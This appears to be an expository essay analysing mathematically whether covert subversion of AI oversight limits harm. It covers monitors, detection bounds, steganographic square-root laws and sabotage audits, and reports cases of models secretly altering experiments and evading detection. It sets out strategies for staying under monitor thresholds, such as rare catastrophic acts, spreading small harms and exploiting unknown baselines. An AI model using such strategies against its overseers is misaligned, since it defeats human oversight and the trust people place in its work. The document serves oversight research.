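# Does Hiding the Subversion of AI Oversight Make It Less Effective?

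## What would it mean for covertness to cost effectiveness?

AI oversight is the checking of an AI system's behaviour by overseers, who may be people, ordinary software or other AI systems. Subverting oversight means causing or preparing harm in a way designed to escape the overseer's notice or response. The saboteur may be an AI system with aims its developers never intended, or a person who has tampered with the system. This has become a practical problem because companies let AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a command line) write code and run experiments. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, gives an example of such harm in which a model alters the results of AI safety research.

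One reassuring argument is that saboteurs of AI oversight must limit the harm they do to stay hidden, so an overseer who sees nothing wrong can infer that nothing very bad is happening. Whether this argument works depends on how "hidden" and "harm" are measured, and one natural way of measuring them makes its claim about saboteurs true whatever the facts are.

### What overseers examine

The monitor is the part of oversight that flags what looks suspicious. It is often a second language model that reads a record of the agent's work and gives that record a suspicion score. The record may include the agent's actions (commands run, files changed), its outputs, and its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts).

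Chain of thought is useful for monitoring only under some conditions. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) names legibility, meaning that a person can follow the text, and coverage, meaning that the text contains all the reasoning the model needed for its final output. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that a monitor must be able to use the text to catch dangerous behaviour. The gain can be large when these conditions hold. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, monitors caught OpenAI's GPT-5 doing a hidden side task 52% of the time when they saw only its visible work, and 80% of the time when they could also read its reasoning.

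Overseers can also inspect training data. Data poisoning changes a model's behaviour by planting examples in that data. This can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Overseers can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the internal activity those weights produce. Anthropic reports doing a limited amount of this last kind of inspection on its recent models.

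A monitor can miss harmful cases or flag harmless ones, so evaluating it requires two numbers. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. A monitor that flags everything has a perfect detection rate, but its false alarm rate is 100%.

Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, show that catching more sabotage also brings more false alarms. A human researcher ran ten AI safety experiments honestly and produced twelve sabotaged versions. Working with AI help, 25 auditors judged the records one at a time and gave each a probability of sabotage. Flagging every record rated 54% or higher catches 51% of the sabotage, with a false alarm rate of 31%. Lowering the threshold to 30% catches 82% but raises the false alarm rate to 73%. *Monitoring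 Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, scores a monitor by multiplying its detection rate by the share of harmless cases it doesn't flag. By that measure, the 54% threshold scores about 0.35 and the 30% threshold about 0.22, compared with 0.25 for a coin toss.

Flags are even less reliable when sabotage is rare. About half of the audits in that study concerned sabotaged records. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if sabotage occurred in 1% of real projects and the error rates stayed the same, only about 1.6% of the flags at a 50% threshold would be for real sabotage. Monitors in daily use therefore need low false alarm rates. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of ordinary internal traffic.

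### A worked example

Suppose an AI agent runs experiments for a research team that wants to know whether a new safety technique works. Each experiment produces a noisy score. Honest runs average 70, with a standard deviation of 3, so about two thirds of them land between 67 and 73. The agent reports the scores and could nudge them upward to make a poor technique look good.

Effectiveness is how much of the intended harm the influence achieves. Here that is the number of points the agent adds to the average, whether or not anybody notices. Covertness is how hard it is for a given overseer, with given information, to tell the influence from normal behaviour. Its opposite, detectability, can be measured as the monitor's detection rate minus its false alarm rate. (For the best possible detector, this gap is the total variation distance.) When detectability is zero, the monitor may still flag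 reports, but it flags doctored ones exactly as often as honest ones.

Suppose the monitor flags any score above 76, which includes 2.3% of honest scores. Suppose too that the agent can only add the same amount to every score. If it adds 1 point, the monitor flags 4.8% of its scores; if it adds 3 points, 15.9%; and if it adds 6 points, 50%. Subtracting the 2.3% false alarm rate gives detectabilities of 0.025, 0.136 and 0.477.

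These pairs trace the harm-detection frontier, the greatest harm achievable at each level of detectability, for a fixed overseer and a fixed means of attack. Write S for the set of strategies open to the attacker, H(s) for the harm that strategy s does, and D(s) for its detectability. Then

H*(d) = the largest H(s) among all s in S with D(s) ≤ d.

In the example H*(0) = 0, H*(0.025) = 1, H*(0.136) = 3 and H*(0.477) = 6.

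H* can never fall as d rises, because any strategy that satisfies a strict limit on detectability also satisfies a looser one. Loosening the limit only adds options, so the most harmful option can't become less harmful. This argument doesn't depend on AI, monitors or the type of harm. The weak claim that a saboteur can't do more harm by accepting a tighter limit is therefore true by definition. It is also nearly uninformative, because it holds even if H* is the same at every d. This happens if the most harmful strategy available is undetectable, in which case covertness doesn't reduce effectiveness.

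A small change to the example is enough to raise H*(0) above zero. Suppose the agent can alter each score as it likes, and it replaces every score below 70 with exactly 70. The average rises by about 1.2 points. The monitor, which looks only for scores above 76, still flags 2.3% of reports, so H*(0) is now at least 1.2. An overseer who plotted the scores would see half of them at exactly 70 and would immediately notice the tampering. Whether the same change is covert therefore depends on what information the overseer has.

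### What is left to find out

The interesting questions about a frontier are how effective subversion can be at zero detectability, how much effectiveness changes as detectability rises, whether the same curve applies to every means of attack, and whether the curve stays fixed.

Research on steganography, the hiding of a message inside material that looks ordinary, has produced a similar curve. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) considers AI agents that pass secret messages inside their normal traffic. The more information they hide in each round, the more their traffic generally differs from that of innocent agents. For any fixed false alarm rate, there is therefore a threshold above which detection is feasible and below which no test based only on the traffic can flag colluding agents appreciably more often than innocent ones. The curve's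 height at zero is positive for practical purposes, because agents that send information slowly enough can escape these tests. The frontier in that work measures hidden information rather than damage, so it doesn't show how much harm those agents could do.

The slope matters most to people who have to decide whether a system is safe to use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, distinguish it from a risk report, which describes how much risk there is without arguing that the risk meets a preset level. Either document may rely on a tradeoff between covertness and effectiveness. In its 2026 update, Anthropic considers a model that repeatedly does safety research slightly badly by writing buggy code or reporting fake data. It judges the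 scale of the risk and the likelihood of detection to be "closely correlated" for this kind of harm. Researchers who watch the quality of the model's work would notice frequent and severe sabotage. They might miss sabotage that was rare and mild, but it would do little harm.

This claim, that H* stays low until detectability is high, is much stronger than the weak tradeoff. It rests on a judgement about how attentive the researchers are rather than on a measured curve, and Anthropic concedes in the same passage that low-level sabotage may look like innocent error. The auditing study gives some reason to doubt the claim. Its saboteur set out to change each experiment's main conclusion, yet auditors who had 90 minutes and knew that sabotage was as likely as not did little better than chance. However, the saboteur had the unusual advantage of seeing the honest result first, and a few well-chosen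 distortions are a different means of attack from a long series of small ones.

The shape of the curve also depends on what can be assumed about the text the monitor reads. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) identifies two ways a safety case based on such monitoring can fail: the model may not write down its reasoning, or it may encode it. For the safety case to hold, the text doesn't have to faithfully describe everything the model computes, and it can include irrelevant passages, as long as the dangerous reasoning appears in it.

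Claims about tradeoffs often mix several means of attack. In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) planted one malicious agent in small teams of language-model agents, tried four strategies, and concluded that subtlety trades off against disruption. Two of the strategies appear to fit that conclusion. In teams without a leader, an agent that kept arguing for a second-best answer was the easiest for their detector to catch, with an F1 score of 78 (F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct). An agent that merely padded the discussion was the hardest, at 65. On multiple-choice questions, the first agent cut the team's accuracy from 85% to 73%, and the second only to 83%.

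But the padding raised the amount of text the team had to generate from about 6,500 tokens a question to 10,900, a far larger increase than any other strategy caused. If the harm is measured by cost, the stealthiest strategy is therefore the most damaging. The ranking by accuracy also changes with the task. On programming problems, the easily detected agent lowered accuracy from 84% to 74%, while one that quietly shifted the question, and was harder to detect, lowered it to 51%. The detection scores, however, come only from the multiple-choice discussions. With four strategies compared, there is no evidence that any of them lies on a frontier.

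The same holds for most tests in which a model tries to do harm unnoticed. Each result shows what one model achieved with one balance of caution and ambition, so it gives only a lower bound on H*. Anthropic (2025) warned in its pilot report that two of its sabotage tests were sensitive to how the model traded effectiveness against subtlety, and that this balance was hard to tune.

### Skill can look like the absence of a tradeoff

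The frontier also moves when the attacker or the monitor improves. METR gave agents a main task and a secret side task, and set each monitor's threshold to flag 5% of innocent runs. More capable agents were better at finishing the side task unnoticed, and more capable monitors caught more attempts. The result for agents doesn't rule out a tradeoff between covertness and effectiveness, because it compares agents with different frontiers.

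A stealthier agent can do more harm than a less stealthy one even if hiding makes each agent less effective. Suppose two agents doctor scores with different skill. The weaker one can add 1 point at a detectability of 0.10, or 2 points at 0.30. The stronger one can add 4 points at 0.05, or 6 at 0.25. If the weaker agent adds 2 points and the stronger one adds 4, the stronger agent is both stealthier and more harmful, even though it gave up 2 points to be harder to detect. Statisticians use the term Simpson's paradox for a trend that reverses when different groups are pooled.

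METR's main measure could not have shown whether covertness reduces effectiveness, because it counts only the runs in which an agent both completes the side task and avoids being flagged. An agent that fails the task therefore scores the same as one that gets caught. (METR also reports results for the successful runs alone.) Testing for a tradeoff requires keeping the agent and monitor fixed, asking the agent to do more harm, and measuring how the detection rate changes.

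### Hidden from whom, and when

Much harm goes unnoticed because nobody looks for it. In 2026 the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic about incidents in which its models had acted outside their tests. By the company's account, the earliest occurred in April and went undetected for about three months, until staff began to review the transcripts. In one incident the model worked out that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a later company report, mentions that Anthropic had also not noticed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens content.

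Harm like this is unobserved, and calling it covert confuses the question. If the score-reporting agent writes 78 in its summary while the log beside it shows 70, anyone who opens the log will see the fraud. The agent gave up no effectiveness to hide it. One of Anthropic's monitors sampled only 0.2% of some internal traffic, and better judgement would not let it flag a transcript it never read. Overseers can catch unobserved harm by widening coverage, but they need a better test or more information to catch influence that still looks normal under inspection.

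Models can also interfere openly. In test scenarios Anthropic describes on its Alignment Science blog, several models made unauthorised changes and disclosed them, while another secretly changed an AI lab's experiment and let the run appear successful.

How covert a model is also depends on the stage of oversight. Anthropic deliberately trained a model to put flaws into code, but only under conditions that its pre-release audit did not happen to create. The audit missed this behaviour, but the company's monitoring of models in use detected it, and its screening tools detected the data that had produced it. A single figure for the model's detectability would have hidden this difference between stages.

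Data poisoning shows this more clearly, because the attacker has to get past more than one check. According to Anthropic, a model that wanted to give its successor bad aims would need enough poisoned data to change the successor. Each example would have to be too subtle to incriminate the model, and the total amount of visibly suspicious material would have to be too small to prompt an investigation. Anthropic expects the data to be much easier to make for a narrower change that appears only in particular circumstances. In that case, it expects the difficulty to come earlier, when the model has to avoid alerting an automated monitor while writing the code that generates the data.

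## What does detection theory say hidden influence can achieve?

A harm-detection frontier drawn for one monitor may reflect that monitor's weaknesses more than the saboteur's limits. For example, the monitor that flagged scores above 76 missed an agent that raised every low score to 70, which a better monitor would have caught. Detection theory, a branch of statistics, avoids this problem by calculating how well the best possible monitor could do with the same information. If four conditions hold, this gives an upper limit on the harm any strategy can do at a given level of detectability.

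### The largest gap a detector can open

Let x be everything the overseer sees over some period, such as the full transcript of an agent's work. An honest system produces each record x with probability p(x), and a subverted system produces it with probability q(x). Call these distributions P and Q. The overseer has to decide which distribution x came from, a task statisticians call hypothesis testing. Khazraei and Pajic (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, describe the detection of falsified sensor readings this way and treat Q as unknown to the overseer, because the attacker controls it.

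Suppose an agent writes changes to a company's software, and the overseer can see only whether each change is clean, has a minor bug or has a serious flaw. The probabilities of these outcomes are 90%, 9% and 1% for an honest agent, and 80%, 15% and 5% for a subverted one.

If A is the set of records a monitor flags, the monitor's detection rate is Q(A), its false alarm rate is P(A), and the gap between them is the sum of q(x) − p(x) over the records in A. Flagging serious flaws adds 4 percentage points to the gap and flagging minor bugs adds 6, while flagging clean changes takes away 10. The best rule is therefore to flag only the two kinds of fault. It flags 20% of the subverted agent's changes and 10% of the honest agent's, a gap of 0.10.

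The same reasoning works for any P and Q. The widest gap comes from flagging exactly those records that the subverted system is more likely to produce, and its size is the total variation distance:

The total variation distance TV(P,Q) is the largest value of Q(A) − P(A) over all sets A, which equals the sum of q(x) − p(x) over all x with q(x) > p(x).

Total variation distance (TV) is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never produce the same record. No detector's detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate plus TV. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* proves this from the fact that the set of flagged records is one of the sets over which TV takes the maximum.

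In the example of the agent that adds points to experimental scores, the best possible monitor does much better than the one that flags scores above 76:

| Points added to every score | Gap when flagging above 76 | Largest possible gap (TV) | Threshold that achieves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.132 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 0.136 | 0.383 | 71.5 |
| 6 | 0.477 | 0.683 | 73 |

An overseer might not want the monitor with the largest gap, because it can raise many false alarms. A threshold of 70.5, for example, flags 43% of honest scores. When the overseer caps the false alarm rate, the best monitor flags only records whose ratio q(x)/p(x) is above some cutoff. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) attributes this result to the Neyman-Pearson lemma. If the software company can tolerate false alarms on at most 1% of honest changes, its best monitor flags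 only serious flaws and catches 5% of the subverted agent's changes.

### From detectability to harm

Now suppose that each record x corresponds to an amount of harm h(x), which lies between 0 and some maximum B. The extra harm from subversion is the expected harm under Q minus the expected harm under P:

extra harm = the sum of h(x) × [q(x) − p(x)] over all x.

Records that the subverted system is less likely to produce contribute zero or a negative amount, so leaving them out can only make the sum larger. For the remaining records, h(x) is at most B, so replacing h(x) with B also can't make the sum smaller. What remains is B times the sum that defines TV. Therefore

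extra harm ≤ B × TV(P,Q).

If a minor bug does 20 units of harm and a serious flaw does 100, the honest agent's expected harm is 2.8 per change and the subverted agent's is 8. The extra harm is 5.2, and the ceiling is 100 × 0.10 = 10.

The bound also follows from a proof in the lecture notes *Lecture-27* that one can always pair the outputs of two distributions so that they differ with probability exactly TV. If TV is 0.01, we can imagine the honest and subverted systems running side by side and producing the same record 99% of the time. Harm can differ only in the other 1% of cases, and then by at most B.

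Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, makes a related argument about models that behave well in tests and badly in use. If losses are bounded, the difference in risk between the two settings has an upper limit that depends on how much information about the setting is available in the parts of the model that drive its decisions. Santos-Grueiro stresses that this does not guarantee safety.

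A saboteur can reach the bound. Suppose the subverted coding agent stops adding minor bugs and adds only serious flaws, so that its probabilities are 80%, 9% and 11%. TV is still 0.10, but the extra harm rises from 5.2 to 10. A saboteur can also behave honestly with probability 1 − ε and cause the worst possible outcome with probability ε. If an honest system does no harm, TV equals ε and the extra harm equals the bound, εB. At a fixed TV, a saboteur therefore does the most damage by behaving normally nearly all the time and causing as much harm as possible the rest of the time.

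### Rare catastrophes

The bound becomes less reassuring as B, the harm from the worst outcome, grows. With a TV of 0.01, the extra harm is at most 1 if B is 100, but it can be as high as 10,000 if B is 1,000,000. Reducing that 10,000 to 1 would require a TV of one in a million, which an overseer could not confirm with ordinary testing. A system that causes a catastrophe at random in one run out of a million has a 99% chance of getting through 10,000 test runs without causing one.

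(These figures are for a single record. Evidence accumulates over repeated actions, and according to Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023), in *Information Forensics and Security*, someone hiding data in n images with an imperfect method must keep the total roughly proportional to the square root of n to avoid near-certain detection.)

TV can be tiny even when the catastrophic act is easy to recognise, because harmful runs are so rare. A monitor that flagged only that act would then catch every harmful run with no false alarms. Expected harm may be far below the bound if the monitor can block the act before it takes effect, but the bound is the relevant figure if the monitor can only report the damage afterwards.

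Researchers who work on data privacy have run into the same weakness. Differential privacy is a standard that limits how much an algorithm's output distribution can shift when one person's data change. A common version requires that, for every set S of outputs,

Q(S) ≤ e^ε × P(S) + δ.

*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that when ε is 0, δ is the total variation distance. The privacy blog *Ted is writing things* shows that an algorithm can return the number 42 with probability 1 − δ and the entire database with probability δ and still meet the differential privacy standard.

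Requiring a very small TV doesn't solve the problem. According to *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022), a limit tight enough to exclude bad algorithms also excludes all the good ones. AI overseers would face a similar difficulty. In the scoring example, a research team whose honest average drifted by 0.00001 points would exceed a TV limit of one in a million.

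Setting δ to 0 gives a much stronger guarantee. The bound is then purely multiplicative, and *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) points out that even very unlikely events must keep approximately the same probability. Expected harm under Q is at most e^ε times expected harm under P, whatever the value of B. If an honest system has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe and e^ε is 2, a subverted system has at most a two-in-a-billion chance. Privacy engineers can guarantee this because they choose the output distributions themselves, as *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) describes, but an AI overseer has to infer the distributions from samples. No practical number of runs would show that a one-in-a-billion event had become five times as likely.

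### The four conditions

An overseer can use the bound as a guarantee if:

1. harm depends only on what the overseer sees;
2. the overseer knows the honest baseline, P;
3. the overseer has unlimited computing power;
4. harm has a maximum, B.

The inequality assumes only that harm shows in the record and has a maximum. The baseline and computing power matter because the overseer also has to establish that the total variation distance (TV) is small. A monitor's failure to find anything is good evidence that TV is small only if the monitor is close to the best possible one.

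### Harm outside the record

Suppose the coding agent also sends the company's customer list to a competitor, and the overseer never sees outgoing messages. The TV between P and Q can then be zero even though the harm is large. The proof fails at its first step because harm is no longer a function of x.

In control engineering, whether staying hidden limits the harm an attacker can do can depend on how much the attacker knows. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) considers an attacker who falsifies the sensor data used to steer a system, such as the camera images that keep a car in its lane. The harm depends on where the car actually is, but the detector receives only the falsified data. For some unstable systems, an attacker with a very accurate estimate of the system's true state can force it into an unsafe state with a probability of detection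 as close to zero as desired, whatever detector the operator uses. Without such an estimate, the attacker faces a tradeoff, because pushing the system further off course weakens the guarantee of stealth.

What hidden influence can achieve can also depend on how many different actions produce the same observation. *Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs* (2025) studies a controller that sees how a system moves from state to state but not the actions that move it. An adversary who controls those actions is perfectly covert exactly when the transition probabilities stay the same. If different mixtures of actions lead to the same transition probabilities, the adversary can choose the most harmful of them without risking detection. If every mixture leads to different probabilities, the adversary can't change the actions and remain perfectly covert.

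Hidden messages are an especially clear case of harm that monitoring can miss. The harm depends on what the recipient learns, and *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) shows that when the hiding is perfectly secure, any monitor that scores the messages does no better than chance.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) generalises the point. An evaluator must give the same verdict on inputs it can't tell apart, so no evaluator can use behaviour alone to detect a strong model that exactly imitates a weaker one. Adding another monitor improves the evaluation only if it distinguishes two cases that all the existing monitors treat as the same. A second reader of the coding agent's commits wouldn't help detect the theft of the customer list, but a log of outgoing messages would record the theft, and the bound would then apply again.

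### Monitors that fall short of the ideal

Even when the record contains all the relevant information, the overseer may not know what it would look like without tampering. The research team in the scoring example is testing a new technique, so it can't know in advance that honest scores average 70. If the agent reports an average of 73, the technique looks a little better than it is.

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) separates this kind of ignorance from other failures. In its experiments, an assistant tells a customer a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and a monitor has to decide whether the detail belongs to someone else. Xu generated the cases so that he knew the exact TV. In one version, the leaked details leaned towards a particular value that looked as plausible as any other. Here TV could be as high as 1, in which case someone who knew how he generated the cases could identify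 every leak, but a monitor with only general knowledge could not beat chance. An attacker in that position could do the maximum harm and appear completely undetectable to that monitor.

An overseer can try to learn the baseline by running the system again under different conditions. When Xu gave monitors a real second run and a rule for comparing the two, they averaged 90% accuracy, whereas monitors told to imagine the second run scored 50%. But learning a whole baseline can take an enormous number of runs. Ignoring constant factors, a formula Xu cites implies that detecting a difference of 0.01 between two unknown distributions takes about 14,000 samples from each when there are two possible records, and about 10 million when there are a million. An agent's transcript can take far more than a million forms.

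Not knowing the baseline can hurt the attacker too. Barni and colleagues explain that hiding data perfectly in images requires knowing the true distribution of ordinary images. Nobody knows that distribution, so every practical method leaves some statistical trace.

Monitors may also fail to use information they already have. In the main version of Xu's experiment, the most obvious leaks were the wrong type of data, such as a blood group in place of an address. A 20-line program caught all of them without false alarms, but nine language models averaged 60.9% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. That accuracy corresponds to a gap of 0.22, although TV was 1. An overseer who mistook the gap for TV would set the ceiling on harm at less than a quarter of its true value. Telling the models what to check closed 61% of the shortfall, so neither a missing baseline nor a lack of computing power explains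 most of the problem. The strongest models Xu names, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are well behind today's best, though he found no sign that more capable models did better.

An overseer may also lack the computing power to use the best possible monitor. That monitor always exists as a mathematical rule, but running it might take longer than the age of the universe. Cryptography relies on problems of this kind, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that if basic cryptography exists, so does steganography. An overseer with ordinary computers may therefore be unable to tell P from Q even when TV is close to 1.

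The bound still holds if a program can quickly calculate the harm from the record, because "flag every record with harm above t" is then a practical monitor for any level t. Expected harm equals the probability that harm exceeds t, added up over every t from 0 to B. If the gap is at most 0.01 for every practical monitor, each of those probabilities can rise by at most 0.01, so the extra harm is at most 0.01 × B. Limited computing power is dangerous when the harm itself is hard to recognise. For example, a cryptographic backdoor in a model's weights can be impossible to find even for someone who can inspect all the weights.

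Tests of a model's internals have the same limitation. Santos-Grueiro trained models to make it hard for a limited set of probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) to detect whether the model was being tested. He cautions that when these probes fail, the model may still contain information that a better probe could detect.

### Harm without a maximum

If harm has no maximum, expected harm can be arbitrarily large even when the total variation distance (TV) is tiny. For example, a saboteur that acts with probability ε and causes harm of 1/ε² when it acts adds 1/ε to expected harm, which grows without limit as ε shrinks.

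Some other measures of detectability can still limit unbounded harm. One is Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over the records that the subverted system produces. A small KL divergence ensures a small TV. For example, a KL divergence of 0.005 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) keeps TV at or below 0.05. The reverse isn't true, because KL divergence gives heavy weight to outcomes that would be extremely unlikely from an honest system.

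Whether that penalty is enough depends on how common extreme outcomes already are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this question for language model training, where developers often use KL divergence to keep a model close to its original behaviour while raising its reward. The theorems apply equally to harm. When the original distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially, a new distribution can have an arbitrarily large average at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. When the tail is light, the increase in the average must shrink to zero as the divergence does.

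Suppose harm under an honest system has a heavy tail, with a probability of 1/t² that it exceeds t. A saboteur can add at least 10 to expected harm by raising the probability of harm above one million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000. This requires a divergence from the honest distribution of only about 0.00016 nats. Raising the probability of harm above one billion to one in 100 million also adds at least 10, but requires only about 0.0000002 nats. If the honest probability were e^(−t) instead, adding 10 this way would require close to 10 nats, however large t became.

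Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of texts with two reward models and found the results consistent with light tails. An overseer has no comparable sample of catastrophes. Real harms presumably have a maximum, but the overseer must use judgement to estimate both that maximum and the shape of the tail below it. An error in B affects the bound as much as an error in TV does.

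## Can many small hidden harms add up to a large one?

The limits from detection theory apply to whatever the overseer examines as a whole, which may be one action or many. An overseer who examines ten thousand actions together can find a pattern too faint to see in any one of them, but a saboteur also has ten thousand chances to do harm. Whether small harms can add up unnoticed depends on how fast the evidence grows compared with the damage.

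### How evidence accumulates

Total variation distance (TV), the largest gap any detector can achieve between its detection rate and its false-alarm rate, is hard to calculate for many records at once. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over the subverted system's records, is much easier. Each log ratio measures how strongly one record is evidence of subversion.

In the coding example, the subverted agent's changes are clean 80% of the time, slightly buggy 15% and seriously flawed 5%, compared with 90%, 9% and 1% for an honest agent. A serious flaw is five times as likely to come from the subverted agent, so its log ratio is log 5, or 1.61. A minor bug has a log ratio of 0.51. A clean change is slight evidence of honesty, with a log ratio of −0.12. The average log ratio, weighted by how often the subverted agent produces each kind of change, is 0.063 nats per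 change.

The probability of several independent records is the product of their separate probabilities, so the log ratios add, and so do their averages. The KL divergence for n independent records is therefore n times the divergence for one. After 100 changes, the coding agent has produced about 6.3 nats of evidence against itself, which typically means that a subverted agent would be more than 500 times as likely as an honest one to produce its record.

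Pinsker's inequality converts this total back into a limit on what any detector can achieve:

TV ≤ √(KL/2).

El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia*, use the inequality to set a limit for someone hiding data. Keeping the KL divergence below 2ε² guarantees that TV stays below ε. For a TV of 0.1, the limit is 0.02 nats, which applies to all the records the overseer pools, taken together. A saboteur who stays within this limit is fairly safe, because a test that flags 5% of honest systems will catch at most 15% of subverted ones.

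Now return to the agent that doctors experimental scores. Measure the scores in units of their own noise, so that honest scores have a standard deviation of 1, and let the agent add m to each of n independent scores. The KL divergence is m²/2 per score and nm²/2 in total, so

TV ≤ √(nm²/4) = m√n/2.

To keep this bound at 0.1, the agent can add at most 0.2/√n to each score. With 10,000 scores, that is 0.002 each, or 20 in total. With 1,000,000 scores, it is 0.0002 each, or 200 in total. A hundred times as many scores allow only ten times as much total harm, but the total still grows without limit as the number of scores increases.

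The reason is that random noise grows too. The sum of 10,000 honest scores has a standard deviation of 100, and the sum of a million has a standard deviation of 1,000. In both cases the agent's total is a fifth of the ordinary variation. If the agent got greedy and kept adding 0.002 to each of a million scores, the largest possible gap would rise from 0.08 to 0.68. (The exact gap is a little below Pinsker's limit.)

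Whether a total of 200 is worse than a total of 20 depends on what people do with the scores. A research team that uses only the average is better off with more data, because the hidden shift in the average falls from 0.002 to 0.0002. The total matters when each score has its own consequence, such as a payment.

The total can grow only if honest agents sometimes produce the same kind of flaw. Honest coding agents put a serious flaw in 1% of their changes, so a subverted agent that keeps TV below 0.1 can add about 2 extra flaws in 10,000 changes, or about 20 in a million changes. If honest agents never produced such a flaw, a single one would expose the subverted agent. Staying under the same limit would then leave it at most a one-in-ten chance of adding any flaw, however many changes it made.

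### The square root law

This pattern was first proved in steganography. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) traces it from an empirical study in 2004 to a conjecture in 2005 and a first proof in 2006. Ker's *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (2006) considered a sender who spreads a message over many images and an observer who pools the evidence from all of them. It derived the square root limit that Barni and colleagues describe.

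The simplest version of the theorem concerns a single image with n independent black or white pixels. Each ordinary pixel is white with probability p, while each pixel that carries part of the message is white with a different probability q. If the message grows faster than √n, an observer can detect it as accurately as they like, for large enough n, by counting the white pixels. If it grows more slowly, every detector eventually does little better than guessing. The proof of the second result adds up KL divergences, as in the scoring example.

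The pixels in real images aren't independent. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) proved the law for images in which each pixel depends on the one before it, though it still assumed that the sender's changes were independent of one another. Ker notes that the law also requires the sender and recipient to share a secret key whose length is at least proportional to the message's. Otherwise, the observer can detect messages smaller than the law would allow.

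The law also held in early tests. Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, tried three real methods of hiding data in images against four detection methods, and their measurements closely fitted a square root.

Radio engineers found the same limit. *Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) describes a sender who adds a faint signal to background noise while an observer measures the total power over n time periods. The total power of the noise varies by an amount proportional to √n, so the total power of the signal has to stay within that range to stay hidden. The sender can therefore reliably transmit on the order of √n bits. The proof assumes that the sender and recipient share a secret beforehand. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (Che, Bakshi and Jaggi, 2013) proved a square root limit for a digital channel without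 a shared secret, when the observer receives a noisier signal than the recipient does.

*Covert Communication Gains from Adversary's Ignorance of Transmission Time* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2014) shows that a saboteur gains only modestly when the observer doesn't know where to look. If the sender secretly picks one of T time slots, the observer has to watch them all and set a higher alarm threshold, because some slot will look busy by chance. The limit on how much the sender can transmit undetected rises from about √n to √(n log T). Going from a thousand possible slots to a million raises that limit by only about 40%.

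### When hidden volume grows in proportion to n

The square root law depends heavily on the observer knowing what normal noise looks like. Che and colleagues also considered a channel where everyone knows the noise level only to within a range. There the sender can hide a number of bits proportional to n, and the observer gains little by watching for longer.

In the scoring example, suppose honest averages differ from one project to the next with a standard deviation of 0.05, because some projects are a little easier than others. Collecting more scores from one project averages out the noise in individual scores, but the overseer still can't tell whether the project was an easy one. An agent can then add about 0.01 to every score and remain as hard to detect as before. Over a million scores, this adds 10,000 in total, compared with 200 when the overseer knew the baseline exactly.

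An observer can sometimes recover the baseline by measuring the noise during quiet periods, when the sender is inactive. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (Sobers, Bash and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier work showing that this restores the square root limit, but only if the noise stays the same when the sender starts transmitting. The paper adds a jammer whose power changes at random from one period to the next, and shows that the sender can again transmit in proportion to n, even against the best possible detector. For an AI overseer, a quiet period would be a set of records known to be honest and produced under the same conditions as the suspect ones. Such records may be hard to find for a new model or a new kind of task.

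Proportional growth is also possible in other ways. A sender who knows the exact distribution of ordinary images can match it, which is called perfectly secure steganography. Bash and colleagues mention work in which a sender learns the distribution from a growing supply of images. They also note that the limit can disappear when the observer permits the sender to transmit ordinary messages, because sending something is then innocent too. AI agents are usually in this position, since their job is to produce text and code.

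Practical detectors also fall short of the ideal. Dworetzky, Kaziakhmedov and Fridrich (2024), in *Secure Payload Scaling For Source Adaptive Payload Allocation*, found that the amount of data a sender could hide from a given detector grew roughly as the number of images to the power 0.85, over at least tens of thousands of images. At that rate, a hundred times more images allow about fifty times more hidden data, where the square root law allows ten. Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025), in *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, measured powers between 0.79 and 0.85 for four detectors and attribute the growth beyond the square root law to images that barely affect the detector's output. The power generally fell when the observer used a different detector from the one the sender had planned for, even a worse one. Using detectors that a saboteur can't study is therefore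 valuable in itself.

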